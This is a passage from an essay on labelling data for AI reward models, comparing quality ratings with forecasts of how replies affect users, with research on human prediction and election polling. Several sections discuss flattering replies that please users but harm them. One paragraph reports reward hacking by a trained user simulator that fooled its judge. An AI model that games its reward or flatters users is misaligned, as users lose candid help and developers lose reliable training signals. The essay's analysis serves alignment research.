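| Chance that, if asked in six months, she calls the reply helpful | 30% | 65% |
| Missing facts that could change the forecast | Whether anyone shares her bills | Whether anyone shares her bills |
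| Annotator's own rating of the reply (1 to 7) | 2 | 6 |

The flattering reply scores better on immediate feeling and worse on almost everything else. Whoever turns the forecasts into a reward must decide how much a pleasant evening should count against an empty savings account.

The rationale also lets a reviewer check how the annotator reached 42%, which the number alone would not allow. She multiplied a 60% chance of resignation by a 70% chance that sales fall short. A reviewer who knows more about small businesses might change only the 70%. He might also notice that the annotator counted only resignations in the first month. If the woman resigns in the second month, four months of savings would still run out within the six-month horizon, so 42% is too low even on the annotator's own assumptions.

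### Training with and without reasons

Reasons can also show that an annotator misread something. Suppose another annotator puts the chance of resignation at 60% because he mistakenly thinks the woman has already told her boss she is leaving. His forecast matches his colleague's, but developers would want to discard it.

A model trained on answers without reasons has a similar problem. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) points out that people may sometimes prefer a long reply because it is thorough and sometimes a short one because it is concise. A model trained only on the choices can learn the wrong cue. When Just, Jin and colleagues added machine-written reasons to preference data, training needed as little as a third of the examples, and the resulting assistant tended to ramble less.

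The best evidence on human reasons comes from two teams at Alibaba, both of which used the written rationales in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data. They trained generative reward models, which write an assessment before choosing between two replies. With only two options, such a model can easily make the right choice for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found flawed assessments behind roughly 20–30% of correct choices, even among leading models. In one of their examples, the reward model and a human critic in effect made different forecasts of how a message would make a friend feel after losing his job. The model chose a breezy version because it would lift his spirits, while the critic thought that version played down his pain.

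The other team, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split each human rationale into separate points and trained the reward model to maximise

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 if the model chooses the same reply as the human and 0 otherwise. R_rationale is higher when the model finds more of the human's points and puts them near the top of its list. The two are multiplied, so the result is 0 when the choice is wrong, even if the reasons are good, and low when the choice is right but the reasons are poor.

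Wang, Liu and colleagues then ran the same training with R_outcome alone. Adding human reasons raised average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters, and from 80.3% to 84.6% for one with 30 billion. They also used the larger reward model to train an assistant, which scored 69.1% for creative writing with human reasons and 62.0% without.

Training on choices alone made the model's reasons worse. The share of its points that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding human reasons to the reward reduced this share almost to zero. Rewarding reasons alone did not work either, because the model then made choices that contradicted its reasoning.

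Wang, Wang and colleagues found a smaller gain in accuracy. Across seven benchmarks, their reward model averaged 63.4% with human reasons and 61.6% without. (The paper gives the average with human reasons as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The difference was larger when they used the reward models to train assistants. Four AI judges preferred the assistant trained with human reasons in 52.3% of comparisons and the other assistant in 39.4%. The assistant trained with human reasons also gave shorter replies.

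Human reasons are expensive to collect, so few datasets have them. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a critic, a model that predicts how closely an assessment would match a human's, and used it on data without human reasons. They also tried rewarding reasons where humans had supplied them and only choices elsewhere. That did worse than ignoring the reasons, so developers with reasons for only part of their data may need a critic for the rest. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a more detailed critic on 12,000 human critiques. It writes a checklist for each pair of replies and marks every point as covered, missing or wrong. They applied it to another 48,000 pairs that had only choices, and accuracy improved on all seven of their benchmarks.

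The newest result also supports collecting reasons. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reward model chose correctly but for reasons that did not match a reference list. Training on choices alone raised the share of such cases from 11.5% to 21.6%, while rewarding matching reasons lowered it to 5.1%. A language model wrote the reference reasons, so this is weaker evidence for paying people to write them.

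*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that training language models on reasons sometimes made performance worse, depending on how hard the task was. The experiments with reward models all used reasons for quality judgements. They are good evidence that an explanation of a choice contains information that the choice lacks, and the same is probably true of forecasts. But a critic that learns from forecasters' reasons will also learn their mistaken ideas about how people behave.

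### Reasons invented after the choice

A more basic objection is that people often choose first and find their reasons later. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI replies and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reply that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the "morning star". After the swap, the participant praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", although it claimed that Lucifer was a planet.

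Some 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations still referred to the original choice. But the finding fits older research. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that Wu describes, people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Using AI raters does not reliably avoid the problem. When Wu removed DeepSeek-R1's earlier reasoning from the conversation and told it that it had chosen the other reply, it went along with this 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

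So a rationale is poor evidence of what an annotator was thinking. This matters less for auditing than for training a critic. An auditor can check that the woman's savings will last four months, and find the gap in the arithmetic, whether the annotator thought of the savings before or after settling on 60%. But a critic could learn to write convincing justifications for any verdict. The gains at Alibaba suggest that human reasons are still useful, at least for quality judgements.

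Changing the order of the questions may help. Wu suggests that annotators state their criteria before they choose. Chen, Huang and colleagues did something similar when they prepared their training examples in *RightDiff*. A language model first listed the differences between two replies without saying which was better. It then wrote criteria using only that list, and judged the replies afterwards. Human annotators can easily do the first step, and the dog-treat form has them describe the expected course of events before giving any probabilities. This isn't guaranteed to work, because an annotator may make up her mind on first reading, and *RightDiff* tested only models.

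### Common faults in forms

Most faults are easy to repair once someone has noticed them.

| Fault | Poor question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Vague horizon | "Will she end up resigning?" | "What is the chance that she resigns within one month of reading this reply?" |
| No comparison | "How likely are her savings to run out after the flattering reply?" | The same question about both replies, with the same deadline |
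| Leading wording | "How much damage will this reckless advice do?" | "How will her finances change over the next six months, for better or worse?" |
| Two events in one | "How likely is she to resign or borrow money?" | A separate question for each |
| Wrong person | "How likely would you be to resign?" | "How likely is this user to resign?" |
| Forced answer | Any question that the annotator cannot skip | The same question with an "I can't tell" option |

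Leading wording is the hardest problem to spot, because the people who write the form usually have a view about which reply is better. To test for it, developers can ask half the annotators for the chance that the woman resigns within a month and the other half for the chance that she doesn't. The two averages should add up to about 100%. If they are 60% and 55%, the wording is probably shifting the answers, and the developers should rewrite the question before they pay for thousands of forecasts.

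## How well people predict other people's reactions

A well-written form helps little if the annotator cannot predict how the user will react. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have often asked people to predict what others would think, feel or do, and then checked the predictions. Few of these experiments involve AI, but the task resembles an annotator's. People usually do better than chance, by an amount that depends on what they are predicting and how well they know the person.

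### Thoughts and feelings

The psychologist William Ickes devised a widely used test of how well one person can infer another's thoughts and feelings. He films two people talking. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. They watch it again, stop where the other person stopped, and guess what that person wrote. Judges score each guess. In the version that *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* describes, a guess earns two points if its content is essentially the same as the real entry's, one if it is similar and none if it is different. Psychologists call the percentage of available points a person earns *empathic accuracy*.

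In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said that strangers score about 20% on average, while close friends reach 30% and married couples sometimes a little more. People who know only the general theme of the conversation and fall back on stereotypes get about 5%. Hardly anyone scores above 60%. A score of 20% on ten guesses is four points out of twenty, which could be two good guesses and eight complete misses.

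An annotator is a stranger to the user and has only text to go on, but this may be less of a handicap than it seems. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) reviews earlier experiments in which people who heard a speaker guessed the speaker's thoughts about as well as people who also saw the speaker. People with only a transcript did worse, but better than people who watched video without intelligible speech. In the paper's own experiment, 326 American students watched clips of interviews with men from the Middle East and guessed the men's thoughts. The average accuracy score was only 9%, but guesses that stayed close to what the man was saying tended to be more accurate.

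Ickes's test is harder than most forecast forms because people have to infer the content of a particular thought instead of predicting a rating. Studies of how well people predict others' ratings are a better guide to how accurate such forecasts will be. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports experiments in which people predicted how someone else would rate films, jokes, artworks or statements of opinion. The average correlation between predicted and real ratings ranged from .07 to .40 for strangers and from .33 to .68 for romantic partners, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

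The study that most closely matches an annotator's position is *Understanding Annotator Perception* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025), which used 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases. The writers had reported how they felt, how they saw the experience, and whether they meant to buy again or recommend the product. Then 365 Mechanical Turk workers rated the same things from the text alone, with two workers per review. Their ratings agreed moderately at best with the writers' reports. The workers did fairly well at judging whether the experience had been pleasant or fair, and worst at judging how much the writer blamed circumstances. They often could not say what the writer expected to happen next, because the reviews dealt mostly with the present.

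Errors like these carry over to a model that learns from the ratings. Yeo and Jaidka trained a model to predict each writer's reported intention to recommend, sorted into three levels. The model was right 64% of the time when it learned from the workers' ratings of feelings and circumstances, and 73% of the time when it learned from the writers' own ratings.

All these tests concern what someone already thinks or feels. Predicting later feelings is a separate skill, which people have to some degree. In Princeton University's *People prove adept predicting emotional transitions* (2017), the psychologists Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir calculated how often one emotion followed another, using records from people who had noted their emotions repeatedly over time. Other participants then rated how likely each change was. They knew, for example, that someone who feels touchy is fairly likely to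 feel distressed next, and their ratings predicted emotions up to two changes ahead better than chance.

This general knowledge is of limited help in choosing between replies. Thornton notes in *Intuition for other people's emotional dynamics* that the raters knew only the current emotion, not the person or the situation. The woman with the dog-treat plan is in the same mood before she reads either reply, so the annotator has to predict how each reply will change it.

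People became less certain about others' emotions as they predicted further ahead in *How far in the future can we predict others' affective states?* (Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues, 2021), which had 62 people rate changes between 37 emotions over intervals from 15 minutes to four days. A sensible forecaster should be less certain over longer intervals, but this result doesn't show how often the predictions were right.

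People also mispredict their own feelings. *Modelling Affective Forecasts*, a student thesis, summarises a 2003 review by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who found that people are good at predicting whether they will feel good or bad and which emotions they will have, but worse at predicting how strong those feelings will be and how long they will last. They usually overestimate both, an error called the *impact bias*. An annotator who imagines being the user could easily make the same mistake, so asking whether the user will be disappointed is probably safer than asking how disappointed the user will still be next month.

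### Actions and persuasion

Much of what people do is routine and therefore somewhat predictable. In *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, Thornton and Tamir (2021) measured how often one action followed another in film scripts, diaries of people's days, how-to instructions and videos. More than a hundred participants per study then rated, for example, how likely someone who is stretching is to start running. On average, an individual's ratings correlated with the measured frequencies at only .13 to .20.

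People were better at judging which actions occur close together than at judging which comes first. Forecasting a reply's effects requires knowing the order. An annotator may know that people who resign often argue with their families around the same time, but not whether a resignation will start the argument.

A reply's effect is also harder to predict than a routine, because the woman might resign whatever the assistant tells her. Experiments on persuasion and policy measure such effects directly by comparing people randomly chosen to receive a message or some form of help with people who were not.

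Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested 172 campaign messages on 21 issues and asked campaign professionals and ordinary people which ones had persuaded people. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the professionals had little or no advantage.

Other forecasters have done better. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their predictions correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. Otis's *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The experiments tested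 measures such as psychotherapy and soft-skills training. When two policies were compared, 65% of individual experts picked the one with the larger effect.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found even more skill at prediction. They asked 208 academics to predict how hard online workers would work at pressing keys under 15 schemes of pay and encouragement. The average forecast for each scheme correlated at .77 with the actual results. Students and online workers predicted the exact figures less accurately but ranked the schemes about as well.

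One likely reason for the spread is that some options differ more than others. Paying workers more is a different action from merely encouraging them, while two campaign messages on the same issue often make similar points and have small effects. If so, an annotator has a reasonable chance of telling apart the effects of "resign now" and "keep your job while you look for subscribers", but a much poorer chance with two replies that give the same advice in different tones.

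### Reactions in a conversation

An annotator predicting how the brother will react to the long message about an old grievance can at least read the message. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people can predict hostility from the wording of a conversation. The study used pairs of discussions between Wikipedia editors. Both discussions in each pair started politely, but one later turned into a personal attack. People who read only the opening exchange of each discussion correctly picked the one that led to an attack 72% of the time. A program that used signs of politeness and other features of the language was right about 62% of the time.

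This is among the better results for human forecasters, but it depends on knowing that exactly one discussion in each pair would turn hostile, which an annotator predicting reactions to a single message doesn't know. Readers are also less accurate when they have to imagine the reactions of a group they don't belong to, as when non-Republican annotators misjudged what Republicans would find offensive.

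### How often forecasters would pick the right reply

Most developers want to know which of two replies will have the better effect, but many studies report correlations instead. If predictions and outcomes both roughly follow a bell curve, a standard formula turns a correlation r into the chance of putting two randomly chosen cases in the right order:

P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

When r = 0, the chance is 50%. When r = .5, arcsin(.5) is π/6, so the chance is 1/2 + 1/6, or about 67%. The table applies the formula to the correlations above, except in the last two rows, where the researchers tested choices between pairs.

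| What people predicted | Who predicted | What the researchers checked it against | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes and opinions of a stranger | Members of the public and students | The stranger's own ratings | .07 to .40 | 52–63% |
| Tastes and opinions of a partner | The other partner | The partner's own ratings | .33 to .68 | 61–74% |
| Whether a reviewer would recommend or buy again | Two online workers, averaged | The reviewer's stated intentions | .47 | 66% |
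| Which everyday action comes next | One participant | Recorded sequences of actions | .13 to .20 | About 55% |
| Which of two policies works better | One academic expert | Randomised experiments | – | 65% |
| Which conversation turns hostile | Readers of the opening exchange | What the editors later wrote | – | 72% |

Two replies to the same prompt may be harder to order than two random cases, because they usually have more in common. But if an annotator misjudges how cautious the woman is, the annotator will probably make the same mistake in both forecasts, and much of it will cancel out in the comparison. A reasonable guess is that a single annotator would pick the reply with the better effect somewhat less than two-thirds of the time, and more often when the replies recommend different actions. Whether this is more useful than a quality label depends on how often quality labels favor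 the reply with the better effect.

### Random errors and shared errors

Forecasts that are often wrong can still be useful if the errors are random. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (2026) explains that research on how partners see each other separates two measures, how closely judgements follow the truth from case to case and whether they tend to be too high or too low. A forecaster can do well on the first and poorly on the second, like a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high.

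If n annotators make independent random errors with variance σ², and all share a bias b, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n

Suppose the woman would really feel 4.5 out of 7 after the candid reply, and annotators guess 3.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The expected squared error is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 for one annotator's guess and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for the average of nine. Hiring more annotators reduces only the second term, so the expected squared error never falls below 1.

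Shared errors seem to be common. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people infer what is in others' minds, describes patterns of error that result from how people make these inferences. Thornton and Tamir's results on actions also suggest shared errors. Averaging the ratings of more than a hundred people should have removed most of the random error, and it did raise the correlation to between .34 and .38. But this was only 40–55% of the highest correlation that the noise in their data would have allowed. Adding participants would not have closed the remaining gap, because it came from what the participants collectively did not know.

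The most consistent bias in these studies is overestimating effects. Every group in *Politicizing mask-wearing* overestimated how much the messages would do, partly because the messages had no effect on Democrats. The impact bias is also an overestimate. This error is often harmless on a single question. If annotators predict twice the real effect for both replies, they still rank the replies correctly. The error becomes a problem when developers combine answers to several questions. If annotators predict feelings twice as strong as the real ones but judge the risk of bankruptcy correctly, feelings will count for twice as much as the developers intended.

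A bias against candour would be worse than one that affected all forecasts equally, because it would lower the forecasts for candid replies and raise them for less candid ones. In *You Can Handle the Truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) assigned people to be honest, kind or conscious of how they communicated in every conversation for three days. Other people predicted what this would be like. Honesty was more pleasant, created more connection and did less harm to relationships than the forecasters had expected.

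Suppose two replies to the dog-treat question are both friendly and differ only in that one includes a sentence pointing out that nobody has yet offered to pay. In six months, the woman would have a 55% chance of calling the franker reply helpful and a 45% chance of calling the other one helpful. If annotators all overestimate how much the extra sentence will upset her and put the franker reply 15 points too low, they will forecast 40% against 45% and favour the wrong reply. Adding more annotators who share this bias would only make developers more confident in the mistake. The original pair is safer, because its forecasts of 65% and 30% could be off by much more without changing which reply ranks higher. A bias against candour would therefore lead to the wrong choice mostly in close cases, and an assistant trained on thousands of them could gradually learn to leave out unwelcome sentences.

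Levine and Cohen's evidence is only indirect, however, because their forecasters mostly judged what honesty would be like for the speaker, while an annotator judges what it will be like for the listener. People who try to be honest for three days also choose their words for friends, relatives and colleagues who already know them. A chatbot has no such relationship to draw on, so its criticism might hurt more, but it might also hurt less because users don't have to maintain a relationship with the chatbot afterward.

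The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer a rough check on how much people dislike unwelcome replies. Participants rated disapproving replies less than one point lower than flattering ones on a seven-point scale, while the invented annotator in the dog-treat example expected a three-point gap in how the woman would feel. Rating a reply is different from feeling good after it, and losing hope of a new career may hurt more than losing an argument. Still, developers should be suspicious of a forecast gap several times larger than the measured one.

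### Language models as forecasters

A language model can forecast reactions for a fraction of what an annotator costs, and it can predict average reactions very well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at .85, at least as strongly as human forecasters' predictions did. It did just as well on unpublished experiments, which it could not have memorised. Like the human forecasters, it tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

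Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, but predicting one user is a different task from predicting an average over hundreds of people, and general ability helps less with it than one might expect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, tested whether models could write a particular person's next message, given a sample of that person's earlier writing. They used Reddit discussions and chatbot conversations from the PRISM dataset. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each model's message with the real one and rated which was more likely to come from the user. GPT-5 scored little better than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, and tended to write long, hedged messages that sounded like an assistant.

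The researchers then trained the small model with a reward for writing messages that a judge could not tell from the user's own. Afterwards, human readers who saw one of its messages beside the real one picked the model's as genuine 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit. The model imitated users well, but this does not show that it knew how the user would react. On conversations from another dataset, its messages scored only 0.32 out of 1 for similarity to what the user had written. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not regard this as a failure, because the same person could plausibly have said many different things. A forecaster has the stricter task of predicting which one the user will actually say.

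The training also produced reward hacking in early tests. The judge rated some simulated messages "more human" than messages written by people, and the researchers capped the reward to discourage this. A simulated user that learns to seem convincing can mislead developers more easily than an obviously artificial one.

Models may also err in a different direction from people. Human annotators may expect criticism to hurt users more than it does, while a model that imagines users as patient and reasonable, much like an assistant, could expect them to take it more calmly than they do. No result above tests this directly. Until developers have checked a model's predictions against real reactions, they could sensibly use it as a second opinion and look more closely at cases where its forecast differs greatly from the annotators'.

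### What makes forecasts better

In 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, imagining oneself in the other person's position made people slightly less accurate on average, by 0.23 standard deviations. When the researchers described eight tests of this kind to 336 people, about two thirds expected it to improve accuracy.

Asking the person works much better. In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Beforehand, some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

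| What the predictor did first | Correlation with the partner's ratings | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | .50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day in the partner's life | .39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half of the statements | .65 to .66 | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all of the statements | .81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

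By the formula above, asking about every statement raises the chance of ordering two statements correctly from 67% to 80%. People who asked about half of the statements improved only on those they had discussed. The statements were mostly unrelated, so an answer about one didn't help predict the others. In real life answers are often related, and someone who learns how the woman handled her last financial scare can probably better predict how she will handle the next one.

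These results are not evidence against forecast questions, because everyone in the experiments, including those without special instructions, was already trying to predict another person. An annotator who rates quality may not be thinking about the user at all, and Eyal and colleagues accept that a prompt to consider someone can help people who would otherwise forget what they know about that person. The results do support giving annotators facts about the user. Annotators can rarely contact the user, but developers can ask volunteers a few questions when they collect the prompts. For the dog-treat plan, they could ask whether anyone shares her bills, how soon she could find another job, and what she would do if sales were slow. The assistant could ask the same questions in the conversation, which would improve both its advice and the forecast.

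When no such facts are available, forecasters can start from how people in similar situations usually behave. Hodges and Kezer found that students' guesses tended to be more accurate when they matched stereotypes about Middle Eastern men, although the researchers had expected those stereotypes to mislead the students. An earlier study they describe found the same for stereotypes about new mothers. The stereotypes probably helped because they contained some truth, and many of those about the men were neutral or positive. False or hostile stereotypes would make forecasts worse and could also lead an assistant to treat users unfairly. Where records exist, developers should give annotators measured rates instead of having them rely on their own impressions.

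Knowing how often an outcome occurs matters most when the outcome is rare. Suppose five in every 100 messages like the one to the brother lead to a lasting break, and an annotator correctly classifies 72% of both the harmful and the harmless messages. She will flag 3.6 of the five harmful messages and 26.6 of the 95 harmless ones, so only about 12% of her warnings will be right. If she knows how rare breaks are, she can give most of the flagged messages a probability of around 12% instead of treating each break as likely.

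Ickes told Bye that giving people feedback on what someone had really been thinking raised their empathic accuracy for that person by about 10% within one session. Annotators seldom meet the same user twice, so this gain may not extend to new users. Feedback on many users could still correct a general error, such as overestimating how long criticism hurts. Paying people for accuracy can also help. In Ickes's research, men initially tried less hard than women to guess accurately, but they did as well once he paid them. Developers could pay annotators a bonus for accurate forecasts if there is a way to learn how the outputs affected users.

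Averaging is the simplest way to reduce random error. If each annotator has a 65% chance of picking the better reply and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right 72% of the time and a majority of nine 83%. The gain is smaller when annotators make the same errors, as they usually do to some extent. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the average forecast was more accurate than about 96% of the individual forecasts. To limit shared errors, annotators should forecast before they see one another's answers, and developers should recruit people with different backgrounds, since annotators who all believe that nobody can take criticism will make much the same mistakes.

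Developers can also select good forecasters, but confidence and job title don't reliably identify them. In the couples experiment, predictors thought they had got an average of 13.7 of the 20 statements exactly right, but the actual average was 6.2. Those who had asked their partners were much more accurate than the rest but hardly more confident. Experience helped the academics and practitioners who predicted the effects of messages about masks, but not the campaign professionals in Broockman and colleagues' study.

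Personal traits may also affect how well people predict reactions. *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions* (2025) links loneliness to poorer predictions of how emotions change. Screening applicants for loneliness would be intrusive, and many lonely people are probably good forecasters. Testing all applicants on past cases with known outcomes is fairer and more direct.

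Such a test needs many pairs of replies. On 50 pairs, an annotator whose true accuracy is 65% will typically score about seven percentage points too high or too low by chance. That error is as large as the difference between the policy experts and the people who read the Wikipedia discussions. With 400 pairs, the typical error falls to just over two points, and developers can begin to distinguish skill from luck.

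## Whether a forecast tells the model more than a quality score

An annotator who forecasts reactions may pick the reply with the better effect a little over 60% of the time. Whether that justifies the extra work depends on how often quality labels favour the same reply. Saying that forecasts carry "more signal" can mean several things, most of which have little to do with helping the user.

### Bits, agreement and later benefit

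One way a forecast could tell the model more than a quality score is by holding more information, measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question holds one bit if both answers are equally likely, so a choice between two replies holds at most one bit. A position on a six-step scale holds up to 2.6 bits, and a probability rounded to the nearest 10% holds up to 3.5. The annotator who filled in the dog-treat form gave eight probabilities, which could hold almost 28 bits. But someone who filled in the form by rolling dice could produce just as many bits, and a model would learn nothing about the woman from them.

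"More signal" can also mean that raters agree more. Agreement is easy to measure because it doesn't require following up with users. However, two annotators who both like long replies will agree on the longer one even when the extra length helps nobody. Democrats and Independents likewise agreed about what would offend Republicans, but neither group predicted it well.

Developers need labels that are higher when the user later benefits more. The number of bits and the level of agreement can both rise without this correlation improving.

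### A model of label error

Suppose annotators score many replies, and each score is

label = a·U + b·S + noise

Here U is the reply's later benefit to the user and S is its surface appeal. Both have variance 1, and for now they are independent. The weights a and b set how strongly each affects the score. The noise has variance v and differs randomly between annotators, but all annotators respond to surface appeal in the same way, so S is an error they share.

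Averaging the labels of n annotators leaves a·U + b·S unchanged and reduces the variance of the noise to v/n. The correlation between the average label and later benefit is therefore

a / √(a² + b² + v/n)

The correlation between two annotators' labels, a measure of their agreement, is (a² + b²) / (a² + b² + v). The table applies both formulas to four sets of weights invented for illustration, because nobody has measured these weights for either kind of label.

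| Label | a | b | v | Correlation between two raters | Correlation with later benefit: one rater | Five raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Forecast with less weight on appeal | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Forecast with the same weight on appeal as the quality score, and more noise | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.55 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
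| Forecast with little weight on appeal and a lot of noise | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

Raters agree much more on the quality scores than on the forecasts in the second row, but they agree mostly about surface appeal, and the quality scores predict later benefit less accurately than the forecasts do.

The forecasts in the third row are as sensitive to appeal as the quality scores, and they are noisier. Hiring more raters averages out the noise, but it doesn't change the ratio of b to a, so the forecasts can become as good as the quality scores but no better. With enough raters, forecasts do better than quality scores only if they reduce the error that raters share.

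The very noisy forecasts in the last row do worse than quality scores with one or two raters, about as well with three, and better with four or more. A developer who tested such a question with one rater per reply would probably drop it, although it would be the best of the four with enough raters.

Training a reward model on tens of thousands of pairs of replies averages out much of the individual noise, much as a large panel would, even if only one person labels each pair. A liking for praise or length that many labelers share doesn't average out, so the reward model learns it. The last column is therefore probably the best guide to what the assistant will learn.

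The least realistic assumption is that benefit and appeal are independent. Clear, well-organised replies, for example, are often both more appealing and more useful. If U and S correlate at 0.5, a single quality score correlates with later benefit at 0.55, slightly better than the 0.52 for a forecast from the second row. With unlimited raters the forecast is still better, but only by 0.90 to 0.76. For flattery, the correlation between U and S may be negative. If it is −0.5, the two terms in the quality score cancel out, and the score contains no information about later benefit, however many raters are used. The forecast from the second row would still correlate with later benefit at 0.69 with unlimited raters. This is another reason to save forecasts for tasks where pleasing replies are often bad for the user.

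### Asking voters who will win

The best-known test of a similar change of question comes from election polling. Pollsters usually ask people whom they will vote for, but they can also ask who will win. Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared the two questions using the same respondents, typically interviewed about a month before US presidential elections between 1952 and 2008. In 345 state races, the candidate most respondents expected to win did so 80.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the candidate most intended to vote for. The two questions pointed to different candidates in 76 races, and the expected winner won about three quarters of those.

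The main problem with asking people how they would vote was that the average state sample contained just 38 people, too few to represent a state. When interviewers returned after the election and asked respondents whom they had voted for, the majority answer matched the state's winner in only 70.4% of races, so people's wrong predictions about their own votes don't fully explain the errors.

Someone who predicts the winner can also draw on what friends, relatives and colleagues plan to do. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that each prediction held as much information as a poll of the respondent and ten representative friends. Since real friends tend to vote alike, it would take a circle of about 20 people to provide that much information. Most of the information was particular to each respondent and did not come from news everybody had seen. This helps explain why averaging the predictions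 worked so well, since people who know different things tend to make different mistakes.

Respondents' own preferences still influenced their predictions. About 71% expected their preferred candidate to carry the state. Some of this is reasonable, because a person's own vote is evidence about how similar people will vote. In the researchers' model, this accounts for about half of the gap between the predictions of the two parties' supporters. After the researchers corrected for partisan bias, predictions from Democrats alone, or from Republicans alone, were more accurate than the voting intentions of both parties together. But they could make that correction only because they knew the results of past elections. Developers can't correct annotators' predictions in the same way until they have followed up with some users.

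Rothschild and Wolfers also collected polls from several countries, in which the advantage of expectations over intentions varied with the time left before the election. In the last 90 days, voters' expectations matched the winner in 83.4% of polls and their voting intentions did in 75.7%. Between 90 and 180 days out, the figures were 73.6% and 56.0%. In earlier polls the order reversed, with expectations right 47.8% of the time and intentions 62.9%. Two Australian elections supplied 86 of those 205 earlier polls, so the reversal may be due more to Australia than to the long horizon. Even so, a measure that predicts better one month ahead may not predict better six months ahead.

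Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, tried a question closer to what respondents know from experience. They asked people what percentage of their social contacts would vote for each candidate. In two polls before the 2016 American election, the answers predicted 67% and 77% of states correctly, while people's own voting intentions predicted 65% and 61%. The social-circle question also did better in both rounds of the 2017 French presidential election. However, it predicted the national gap between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump less accurately.

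One of the American polls also asked for each candidate's chance of winning, and respondents gave Clinton 53% and Trump 43% on average. Galesic and colleagues suggest that people may have been repeating media forecasts of a Clinton victory. If so, respondents shared an error that a larger sample would not have removed. In an article on the 2020 election, Galesic reported that questions about social circles and a question about who would win each state both pointed to a narrow Trump victory in the Electoral College. That was wrong, although the average error across states was still smaller than with the usual question.

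### What voters know that annotators may not

Voters knew many of the people whose behaviour they were predicting, and their own votes were part of the result. An annotator has never met the woman with the dog-treat plan, and their opinion of a reply doesn't affect what she does. Asking "what will she do?" instead of "which reply is better?" gives the annotator no new facts. It can only prompt them to use knowledge they already had, such as what happened when a cousin left a job to open a café.

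The gain is therefore likely to be largest for common experiences, such as family quarrels, debts and job changes, and smallest when the user's life is unfamiliar to the annotators. An annotator who has never known a refugee or a person with an eating disorder has little to draw on and may fall back on the same stereotypes as everyone else.

Developers could adapt the question about social circles by asking annotators to think of people they know who faced a similar decision, then say how many went ahead and how it turned out. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI replies. It might make annotators' errors less alike, since each would draw on different acquaintances instead of a saying they have all heard. But those acquaintances may differ from the assistant's users, and Galesic and colleagues caution that reports from an unrepresentative sample will probably give a biased average.

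### Ranking the same AI replies by two questions

No published study appears to have collected both quality labels and forecast labels on the same AI replies and then checked them against what happened to users. Two projects come close, in that raters ranked the same replies by two questions, but neither project followed up with the people who had asked for advice.

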